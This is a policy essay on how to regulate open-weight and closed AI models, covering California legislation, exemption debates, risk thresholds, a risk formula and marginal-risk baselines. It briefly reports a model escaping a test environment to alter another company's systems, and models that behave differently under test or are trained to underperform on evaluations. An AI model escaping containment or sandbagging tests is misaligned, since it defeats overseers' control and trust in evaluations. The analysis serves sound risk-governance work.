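It is unclear whether the White House has made the change. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished and its coverage unresolved. The White House largely left open developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), so most of them have not been able to read the terms of their exemption.

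The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026, appears to treat open and closed developers alike. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives 31 December as the date for hiring external auditors. These commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they would apply to Meta whether it published a model's weights or kept them private. But because they are management-based, a company could have diligent auditors and an attentive board and still publish a model that poses too much risk.

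### Drafting and redrafting in California

California's SB 1047 is the best-known attempt to impose safety duties that also cover open models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. It would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

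Open-source developers objected that they couldn't shut down copies on other people's machines. The final text limited the shutdown duty to training runs and to models and derivatives that the developer controlled. An open-weight developer would have needed a way to stop its own servers but not to recall downloads. This removed a duty that developers couldn't meet, but it did nothing about the downloaded copies.

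Another part of the bill did cover those copies, and it was closer to an outcome-based standard. It barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties. The rule also covered versions that other people had cheaply fine-tuned. Miller (2024), in *Controversial California AI safety bill raises concerns about future of open-source products*, reported complaints that such liability was unreasonable for developers who sought no profit and could not control how others used their technology. Mozilla, which commented on the bill with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, said the harms it addressed were so far theoretical and warned that it could seriously damage open-source AI. New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California's and Colorado's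 AI Legislation* raised the possibility that developers would share fewer models and that a few institutions would come to dominate.

These complaints are a problem for any outcome-based standard. If a developer is responsible for what strangers do with its weights, the freedom to choose its safeguards helps little unless some safeguard works on downloaded copies. If none does, an outcome-based rule prevents the developer from publishing a sufficiently dangerous model, just as an explicit ban would. Supporters of the rule can accept that result, because the rule would block the release over its risk, not the developer's business model. But they can't also promise open-weight developers that there will always be a way to comply.

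Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, followed it with SB 53, which became law in 2025. He discussed the lessons of the fight over SB 1047 in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It has no shutdown duty and no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so publishing the weights does not exempt a developer. Wiener did not need an exemption for open models because he had dropped, for all developers, the duties that open models could not meet. The law is management-based and does not specify how much risk a developer may create.

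In 2026 open-source developers won a change to California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which does not concern AI. The Act requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, points out that many versions of Linux, a free operating system that volunteers help maintain, have no central accounts. Legislators revised the Act to cover complete consumer products rather than software components, and excluded from the definition of "provider" anyone who distributes a system under a licence to "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

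Slater concludes that open projects should not be exempt from regulation, and that duties should depend on what a developer knows and controls. This principle is sensible, but the revised text does not quite follow it, because it excludes providers according to their licence. A rich company with millions of user accounts would presumably escape the duty if it chose the right licence. This is an exemption, although Slater presents it as a way to leave the work to companies with the means to do it.

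The California AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large providers of AI image, video and audio generators to embed hidden markers in the output, and to revoke the licence of anyone they know has removed the system's ability to do so. GitHub, a platform for sharing code, joined Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face and Mozilla in asking for changes to an amending bill, SB 1000, because open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, disagreed and drafted a letter for Californians to send to their senators. It accused the companies of deliberately misunderstanding open-source licensing and pointed to clauses on conflicting laws in the widely used General Public License. Under those clauses, people who can't obey both the licence and the law may not distribute the software, but the clauses don't clearly let a developer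 cancel the licence of someone who already has a copy and has kept to its terms.

Whoever is right about the licences, cancelling one would not delete the model from anybody's computer. Dropping the duty only for open licences would be an exemption, while applying it only to services that the developer runs would limit it to what the developer controls. An outcome-based version might require that detectors still recognise a certain share of the model's images after a competent person has tried to remove the markers. An open-weight developer could try to meet that requirement by training the marking into the weights, and a host could add the marking on its servers.

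### The arguments over exempting open models

The best argument for relief is that developers of open models cannot perform some duties. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), which Nvidia and more than 250 other organisations also signed, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. A law that required developers to monitor every user would effectively ban open weights, including harmless models. This is a good reason to drop or replace duties that begin after release, but not to drop earlier duties such as testing the model and deciding whether to publish it.

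MacCarthy's case against the August exemption focuses on those earlier duties. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped a misconfigured test environment, reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy sees no reason to test the successor less rigorously just because anyone will be able to download it. A government that reviews only closed models gives less scrutiny to open ones, which it can do less about once they are released.

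Defenders of the exemption reply that testing an open model is pointless, since users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, for instance by fine-tuning, and that this does not excuse developers from installing them. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the host of a closed model can monitor its fine-tuning service and close accounts. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed. The developer and the government would then learn how much harm malicious users could do with the weights, which they need to know before an irreversible release.

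Small developers have a claim to lighter rules, but publishing weights is a poor sign that a developer is small. Meta, Nvidia and Alibaba all publish weights and can afford evaluators. The EU exempts open models only below the systemic-risk level, SB 1047 used a training-cost threshold, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Such thresholds spare a university laboratory the heavier duties without exempting a large company that publishes its weights.

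The competition argument is stronger. Any company with servers can host an open-weight model, which pushes prices down towards the cost of computing. Dille (2026), *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, cited lower costs in its appeal to lawmakers. The Atlantic Council quotes a coalition that called cutting startups off from models available abroad a "tax on intelligence". It also appeals to technology neutrality, the principle that federal law should treat different technologies even-handedly. That principle counts equally against a ban on open models and a review that only closed models must undergo. Competition is a reason to make a review quick and cheap for everyone, and holding all developers to the same outcome would be more neutral than either a ban or an exemption.

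Open weights also help research and defence. The signatories of the industry letter argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that many teams can find flaws in a model they can all inspect. A month's review before release would delay these benefits, but would prevent them only if the model failed.

If a model fails, a government has to decide whether it can enforce a ban. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner opposes requiring federal permission to publish weights, arguing that other countries would build on Chinese technology instead. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* adds that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does, and that a would-be bioterrorist also needs skill, materials and a laboratory. MacCarthy replies that most people get open models through platforms such as Hugging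 Face or large cloud companies, which American law can reach, and that the United States could negotiate with China over the rest.

Such a ban would probably keep a dangerous model away from most companies and casual users, but it would do much less against a well-organised group, which could keep a copy it had already downloaded or get one from abroad. The United States would therefore reduce the risk more by reviewing its own developers' models before release than by banning them afterwards. For foreign models, a ban after release may be its only option. This difference puts American developers at a real disadvantage, but its size depends on whether foreign models are as dangerous as the ones the review holds back.

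### A safe harbour in return for open releases

A safe harbour is a legal provision that shields a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Gupta, Fuller and Speer, October 2026) proposes one for open weights. The protection is from antitrust law, not safety rules. Leading AI companies want permission to cooperate against security threats, including distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a better one. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

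The plan would leave these open models under more scrutiny than the August framework did, because it makes the evaluation a condition of release. It would also give American businesses an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek, which many of them now use because American open models are not released regularly. But it does not cover developers who have no interest in antitrust protection, and the schedule would put pressure on the evaluators. A model can pass or fail an evaluation only if someone has set a risk limit in advance, and a company that has promised a release date would benefit from a vague limit.

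## Stating the outcome: the harm, the limit and the measure

A risk limit has to specify a harm, an acceptable amount of risk and a way to measure that risk. For AI, the measurement is the hardest part. Coglianese and Lazer reserve outcome-based rules for outputs that a government can measure, and fall back on management-based rules for the rest. The government can use a good stand-in instead of observing the output directly. For example, it can calculate a factory's carbon dioxide emissions from the factory's inputs.

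A regulator can't wait to count catastrophic AI-assisted attacks, so a safety standard for AI has to rely on estimates and on imperfect stand-ins, such as a model's score on a virology test. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) points out that outcome-based rules vary in how close the required outcome is to the regulator's real goal, and in who has to prove compliance. A virology score is easy to measure but a long way from the real concern, the number of attacks, which nobody can observe in advance. The developer should probably bear the burden of proof, since an agency can hardly disprove a low estimate for something that has never happened.

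### Choosing the harm and the limit

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes limits on risk from limits on capability and on computing power. A computing threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 operations, can only identify models that deserve a closer look. Capability is easier to test than risk, but a limit on capability leaves out how many people want to misuse a model and whether they can get access to it. A limit on risk covers both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

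A first draft of such a limit might read: "The model must not enable, on average, more than *L* biological attacks a year that each kill more than 50 people." The figure of 50 follows California's SB 53, which counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses SB 53 as a benchmark.

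Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period would suit companies' planning, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take several years. An attack in 2029 that relies on weights published in 2026 should still count against the limit. The annual limit should therefore apply in every year that people can use the model, which for an open-weight model means indefinitely.

The number of separate limits also affects how much risk the standard allows. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. They then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. Allowing 100 in a million for each would have tripled the permitted risk. Likewise, a company with ten AI models just under the limit could pose almost ten times the risk that the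 limit seems to allow. For this reason, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the combined effect of successive releases.

Other industries offer precedents for *L*, but these vary widely. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits between one in a million and one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. They consider regulators, rather than companies, the most legitimate choice to set the limit. Whoever sets it has to weigh a model's benefits against its harms. Maritime regulators have estimated an industry's benefit to society from its revenue, but this method would badly undervalue a model that anyone can download for free.

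Some industries set two limits. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between the limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If an AI standard copied this rule, a host would have to add every cheap improvement to its filters, while an open-weight developer could stop earlier because its next safeguard might require an expensive research project. Both would stay below the upper limit, but the open-weight model could pose more risk to the public.

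### Five ways to measure the risk

A standard could express its limit in any of the following measures. The limits in the table are invented examples.

| Measure | Example of a limit | What it captures | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $1 billion of added damage a year | Likelihood and severity together | Choose favourable assumptions, or reduce common small harms and ignore rare large ones |
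| Probability of a named event | A 1-in-100,000 chance a year of an attack that kills more than 50 people | The outcome that people fear | Prevent the named event and neglect similar ones |
| Uplift | A rise of 1 in 10,000 in a novice's chance of success | What the model adds for a particular kind of attacker | Choose participants or tasks that show little benefit |
| Capability score | 50 out of 100 on a virology test | What the model can do under test conditions | Test with too little computing power, or train the model to do badly |
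| Safeguard failure rate | 1% of expert attempts get past the filters | How well the safeguards work | Test against weak attackers or outdated methods |

Expected harm is the broadest measure, so a developer can reduce it without reducing catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public API access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. About 73% of this would come from phishing and other common attacks. A developer could cut the total substantially by blocking phishing and still leave the model able to help someone break into a power grid. A limit on a named event avoids this problem, but the developer might then ignore other serious harms.

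Uplift is how much a model's help raises a person's chance of causing a given harm. To measure it, researchers give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare the results. The outcome depends heavily on who takes part. According to The Regulatory Review, American regulators first tested airbags with dummies the size of an average man, and the airbags that passed endangered children and smaller adults. A trial with only novices could similarly miss the danger from experts.

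The results of such trials are also imprecise. In Anthropic's expert trials, access to Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores on a written protocol by 1.82, and access to Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anterola and colleagues note that the samples were small and reported without confidence intervals, so the difference may be noise. Ratios can also mislead. Doubling a one-in-a-billion chance of success matters far less than doubling a one-in-ten chance, so Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in risk in absolute terms.

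Capability scores are the easiest to compare, as long as everyone runs the test the same way. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a developer could get a reassuringly low score by stopping the test early. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that a model's capabilities also depend on its prompts and the tools it can use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low score may not show a lack of ability.

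A high score does not prove that the risk is high, either. On a virology test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. Yet according to Anterola and colleagues, measured uplift across the whole process of making and using a weapon remains low because an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill.

Safeguard failure rates are useful for a host but can't serve as the common measure, because users can remove any filter from an open-weight model. Even for a host, a 1% failure rate could be fine for a weak model and far too high for a strong one.

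### A simple model of the risk

Several of these measures fit together in a formula for one kind of attack:

*R* = *N* · *b* · *u* + *q* · *M* · *u*

- *R* is the expected number of attacks a year that succeed because of the model.
- *N* is the number of people who would try in a year to use the model for this attack.
- *b* is the chance that one of them gets the model's dangerous help despite the safeguards.
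- *u* is the uplift: how much that help raises the person's chance of success.
- *q* is the chance in a year that the weights leak.
- *M* is the number of people who would try to use the leaked weights.

The first half of the formula covers people who misuse the developer's service, and the second half covers people who use leaked weights, which have no safeguards around them. For an open-weight model, everyone already has the weights, so *b* is 1, the leak term drops out and *R* = *N* · *u*. The full formula applies to an on-premises model. Its *N* is probably small because only the customer's staff have access, but *q* grows with every site that stores the weights.

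Safeguards affect different terms in the formula. A better filter lowers *b*, which reduces the risk while a host runs the model but not once someone has stolen the weights. Leaving virology out of the training data lowers *u*, so it reduces the risk wherever the model runs. For an open-weight model, *u* has to reflect what attackers could get from the weights after training them further, since they can choose the most dangerous version.

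Failure rates are evidence about *b*, while uplift trials and capability scores are evidence about *u*. Multiplying *R* by the average harm of an attack gives expected harm. If *R* is well below 1 and attacks are independent, *R* is also roughly the probability of at least one attack in a year. Anterola and colleagues use a similar calculation, with a single multiplier for the form of release. They set it at 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access and possibly above 1 for open weights. Splitting that multiplier into *b*, *q* and the numbers of attackers makes it easier to see what a developer would have to change.

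Estimating *u* for a biological attack means breaking the attack into stages. Anterola and colleagues list six, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the chances of completing each stage given success at the earlier ones. Suppose the model raises an attacker's chance of completing the planning stage from one in two to certainty, but only one in 1,000 attackers would get through the remaining stages. The overall chance rises from 0.0005 to 0.001, so *u* is only 0.0005. It would be larger if the laboratory stages became easier, or if attackers had several routes through a stage, such as ordering DNA or taking a sample from nature, because only one route has to work.

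The formula assumes its factors are independent, but they often won't be. Suppose half of the attackers are amateurs who never get past the filters and would gain nothing from the model. The other half are experts who get past them a fifth of the time and would gain two percentage points. Multiplying the averages for the whole group gives half the true risk, because the people who get through are the ones who benefit. Calculating *R* separately for each kind of attacker and adding the results avoids this error.

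Some dependencies are harder to remove. More people may try to attack a more helpful model or steal its weights, so *N* and *q* may rise with *u*. Attackers also share methods. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, *b* could suddenly rise for all attackers, and a host with a low average risk could have a month with far more harm than average.

A leak is also permanent. The formula gives the risk for the first year, but by year *n* the chance that the weights have leaked is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 2%, this chance reaches about 18% after ten years. A hosted model's risk can therefore rise towards that of an open-weight model unless its developer keeps the weights secure for as long as they are dangerous.

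### Why one limit gives different capability limits

The formula shows why a single limit on risk can require different limits on capability. If *R* must stay below *L*, a host can release its model only if *u* is below *L* / (*N* · *b* + *q* · *M*). For an open-weight developer, *u* must be below *L* / *N*. Suppose the same number of people would try to misuse either model. If the host's safeguards stop 19 out of 20 of them and its weights never leak, the host can accept twenty times as much uplift as the open-weight developer. This advantage shrinks as the safeguards get worse or a leak becomes more likely.

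The lower limit for open weights applies only to the dangerous capability, so a developer could still publish a model that is excellent at programming but weak in virology.

Tse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without a formula. Their framework starts with the same "red lines" for open and hosted models. These are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale manipulation. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that a developer needs stronger safeguards. To decide whether a model has crossed a line, the developer considers four dimensions:

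- The deployment environment covers where people use the model and who can oversee it.
- The threat source covers who might cause harm, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to well-funded groups with their own computing power.
- The enabling capability is what the model can contribute to the harm. For open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced group could extract by further training.
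- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm, for example because its DNA suppliers screen orders.

Publishing a model's weights makes the deployment environment harder to control and widens the range of possible attackers, so the framework calls for lower capability limits for open weights. According to the framework, open weights also strengthen resilience, since defenders can adapt the model and run it themselves. Tse and colleagues suggest that this could allow higher capability limits over time, if defences improve faster than attacks.

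The framework then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone maliciously retrains the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, perhaps by offering an API while it continues to evaluate the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If a published model later moves into the red zone, only wider measures such as better DNA screening remain.

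This is the closest existing model for a standard that covers both kinds of release, and it matters that a company that publishes its own weights helped write it. But the framework has no numerical limit and relies on a holistic judgement across the four dimensions, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. At one point it also allows hosted models "higher risk thresholds", although the surrounding argument supports only higher capability limits for the same risk.

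Its use of resilience also raises a problem, because weights published in a well-prepared country are immediately available everywhere else, and an attacker can order DNA from wherever screening is weakest. A developer should probably base its judgement on the least prepared places an attacker could use, which would reduce the credit it could take for good defences at home.

### How developers set their limits now

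Koessler and colleagues propose that developers first set a limit on risk, then model how misuse could lead to harm, and then work out the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. Developers mostly start with the capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both the probability and the severity of harm. xAI named a harm of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI named thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither set a maximum probability for that harm.

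Most of the companies also defined their capability limits with vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and none set a measurable standard for safeguards, like a maximum jailbreak success rate. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. These scores are for written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

The companies' limits on biological risk look similar. Anthropic asks whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI asks whether it could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Google DeepMind asks whether it could give "low to medium resourced actors" uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale". None of these phrases is precise enough to settle a close case. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether Claude Opus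 4.7 crossed even the company's lower threshold.

The limits on cyber risk differ more clearly. Google DeepMind's depends on added harm, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026 and still had no cyber threshold when Anterola and colleagues wrote that July. When GPT-5.5 completed two of the ten simulated network attacks, OpenAI classed it as high-risk, added safeguards and started a programme of trusted access. Mythos Preview did better on the same test but triggered no commitment in Anthropic's policy, so an outsider could not have predicted from the policy what precautions Anthropic would take. California's SB 53 would not correct this difference, because it penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

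Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards for any model that can complete the whole simulated attack within a fixed token budget and number of attempts. This would give companies a common test. But the capability threshold is the same for every form of release, so regulators would still need the risk calculation to decide which safeguards are enough for each.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

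The evidence behind this objection is strong. Anterola and colleagues could not set a usable limit for biological attacks. Records of real incidents can correct a bad estimate of cybercrime, but there have been effectively no sophisticated modern biological attacks. Nobody has observed the whole chain of stages succeed, and the death toll is hypothetical, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 without any data to show it. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

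However, a prescriptive rule depends on the same guesses. A regulator that requires hosts to filter requests assumes that filters stop enough attackers, which is a guess about *b*. A regulator that bans open weights above a certain virology score is guessing about *N* and *u*. Companies likewise accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, even if they never state it. An explicit estimate at least lets critics dispute each number separately.

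This reply answers only part of the objection. Whoever writes a prescriptive rule makes the guess once, in public, and usually has no financial interest in the result. Under an outcome-based rule, each developer makes its own guess and profits from a low one. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest having different assessors estimate different stages of an attack, and having regulators check the estimates or make their own.

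Dividing the inputs between the regulator and the developer would also help. Governments have intelligence about terrorists and criminals, while companies know their models and safeguards. The regulator could therefore publish the values of *N* and *M* for each form of release, and the developer could estimate *u*, *b* and *q*. This would prevent two developers that release a model in the same way from reaching different results by assuming different numbers of terrorists.

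A rough estimate is sometimes enough to judge whether harm exceeds a limit. The $68 billion estimate for Mythos Preview assumes about $500 billion of cybercrime a year, a figure that could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even at the low end, public access would add about $14 billion of harm, well above the $1 billion benchmark. (In SB 53, that benchmark applies to a single incident, so it is only a rough guide to an acceptable yearly total.) For an API restricted to trusted customers, whether the added harm exceeds the benchmark depends on which figure in the plausible range is used, so the calculation supports a decision about public access much better than one about trusted access. Both results also depend on estimates of uplift and access that Anterola and colleagues chose themselves.

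Comparing two deployments of the same model requires less information than checking either against a fixed limit. If the same number of people would try to misuse both, the hosted version has *b* + *q* · *M* / *N* times the risk of the open-weight one. Because *u* cancels out, the regulator wouldn't need to know how much the model helps a would-be bioterrorist. For two different models, it would need to know only how their uplifts compare, which a trial of both could estimate. But the regulator couldn't tell from a comparison whether both models are too dangerous.

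The formula doesn't apply to loss of control, which a model may cause without any malicious user. Anterola and colleagues found no way to model the harm from AI that automates AI research. They instead propose a speed limit that triggers action if a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for three months. This would detect a dangerous acceleration but not measure the risk that remains after a developer has added safeguards. For these risks, management-based rules still seem the better choice.

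## Added risk or total risk: choosing the comparison

A risk limit can apply to the total risk or to the increase that a release causes. Suppose existing models and tools lead to 0.02 expected attacks a year, or one every 50 years, and publishing a new model's weights would raise this to 0.021. A standard that caps the total at 0.01 would block the release, while one that lets each release add 0.001 would permit it. Conversely, the first dangerous model published might raise the total from zero to 0.005, which is under the cap but five times the permitted increase.

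In the formula for an open-weight model, *R* = *N* · *u*, the uplift *u* is measured against what an attacker would otherwise use, so the formula alone doesn't settle which limit to use. If the alternative is a library, *u* includes nearly everything the model contributes. If it is an equally good model that can be downloaded from a rival, *u* is close to zero, and so is *R*, even though the developer's model is the same in both cases. A developer that can choose the comparison can therefore often determine whether its model passes.

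### The case for measuring added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, made the case for marginal risk while the US government was preparing a report on open weights. They pointed out that an open model can give accurate information about a dangerous virus, but so can public websites, so the model's answers alone don't show that it makes an attack more likely. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing any particular misuse:

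1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

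Kapoor and colleagues then applied these steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Four, including those on biological weapons and cyberattacks, lacked the fourth step, the marginal risk itself. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these studies were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

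Measuring marginal risk doesn't always favour open models. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk from sexualised images of real people made without their consent, because users can train an open image model to depict a specific person and easily get around its guardrails. They found a low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, but they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute saw some of the largest jumps in AI hacking skills since its testing began, so a developer could hardly rely on the 2024 finding about software flaws today.

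The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, published the government's report later in 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence about marginal risk either to justify restricting model weights or to rule out restrictions in the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and intervene if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. Kapoor and colleagues do not weigh benefits in their six steps, and they acknowledge that the steps can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

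Later reviews are more cautious about marginal risk. Bengio and colleagues present it as one possible approach, but warn that a release's effect on risk is hard to estimate and that small increases, each acceptable, can add up to a large one. Ziosi and colleagues object that developers use different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare and could hide a rise in total risk. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

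### One release against six baselines

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the baseline matters. A developer wants to publish a model's weights. The standard allows the model to add at most five percentage points to novices' success rate on a test of planning a biological attack. After testers train away the model's refusals, 30% of the novices who use it pass.

| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | Difference with the new model | Verdict |
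|---|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 10% | +20 points | Fail |
| Today's internet search | 13% | +17 points | Fail |
| Best existing open model, refusals removed | 27% | +3 points | Pass |
| Best existing closed model, as the public can use it | 15% | +15 points | Fail |
| Best existing closed model, safeguards switched off | 38% | −8 points | Pass |
| Human experts without AI | 32% | −2 points | Pass |

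Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, divide baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline includes only older technology, such as what was available in 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They find that developers do not consistently say which one they use. Internet search used to be a pre-AI baseline, but search engines now show AI-written summaries, so a trial that gives its control group an ordinary search engine may understate what AI has added.

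The two rows for closed models concern the same model, but their baselines differ by 23 points. The version without safeguards is useful for comparing capabilities, but the public version is better for estimating the risk of a release because most attackers can't switch off a host's filters. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that such filters work well. A single published jailbreak could move the baseline from 15% towards 38%, and the new model would then pass because another company's safeguards had failed.

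Comparing a model with human experts shows whether it could replace an expert, not whether its release adds risk. A model slightly worse than an expert could still add a lot of risk, because few people can recruit a virologist for an attack but anyone can download an open-weight model. Existing models might also fail this comparison, since the best ones already score more than twice as high as human experts on SecureBio's virology test.

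To predict the effect of the release, the developer should compare the new model with the best help attackers can already get. Here, that is the existing open model, so the new model passes by two points. This comparison is fair for judging the release alone, but it leaves out the 17 points that the existing open model had already added to the pre-AI success rate.

### How far open models trail

The post-AI baseline rises whenever someone publishes a better model, so the marginal risk of a release depends on its timing. NTIA used the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. A restriction on open weights works best during that time, because nobody can withdraw the capability once an open model has it.

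For its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking, the UK AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks and the simulated 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The short tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that typically need ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but got only about as far on the network attack as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, on the short tasks, but did worse on the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before V4-Pro.

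The institute has more confidence in its results on the short tasks because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. Those networks also lacked active defenders. The institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Broader measures give a longer lag. Casper and colleagues cite research that puts it at 6 to 12 months, and Bengio and colleagues report about a year on an index of 39 benchmarks, using data from 2025.

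Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026, so open models would match them between August and November if the four-to-seven-month gap held. The institute cautions that its results are not a prediction of whether open models will repeat those two models' unusually large jumps.

The lag measures capability, but risk also depends on safeguards and the cost of using a model. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

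A developer can prevent less harm by waiting if another developer will soon release an equally dangerous model. Suppose an open-weight model would lead to 0.012 expected attacks a year, and another developer will publish an equally dangerous one in five months. If attackers gain nothing from having both, the first release adds only five months of risk, or 0.005 expected attacks. The first developer can truthfully say that its release adds less risk than the yearly figure. But the second developer can make the same argument about a third, and if all of them rely on it, the capability becomes public much earlier than if all of them had waited.

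Tse and colleagues would base the scrutiny an open model gets on how it compares with the best closed models (the closed frontier). Open models that exceed this frontier would get the most intensive evaluation, with outside audits and continuous monitoring. Models level with it would get standardised evaluations, and models well below it would get lighter measures. This concentrates scarce evaluators on the releases most likely to add something new. But because the frontier moves, a model that needed an outside audit in January might qualify for a simple evaluation in December, even though its ability to help a bioterrorist hasn't changed.

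### Ten small increases

Suppose a standard permits each release to add 0.001 expected attacks a year, measured against the world just before that release. That is an average of one extra attack every 1,000 years. If ten developers release models one after another, and each model adds exactly the permitted amount, all ten pass, but together they add an average of one attack every 100 years. After 100 such releases, there would be an average of one extra attack every ten years.

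None of these developers has broken the rule or made a mistake in its estimate. If *T*₀ is the total risk before the first release and *T*₁₀ the total after the tenth, the ten increases add up to *T*₁₀ − *T*₀. The standard limits each increase but not their sum. Comparing each release with a pre-AI baseline would have revealed the problem at the second release, when the total increase reached 0.002.

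Even if attackers only ever use the best model available, the total risk still rises to 0.01 if each of the ten models is slightly more dangerous than the one before, which is a fair description of how AI developers release models. Under the same assumption, nine copies of the first model would add almost nothing to the risk.

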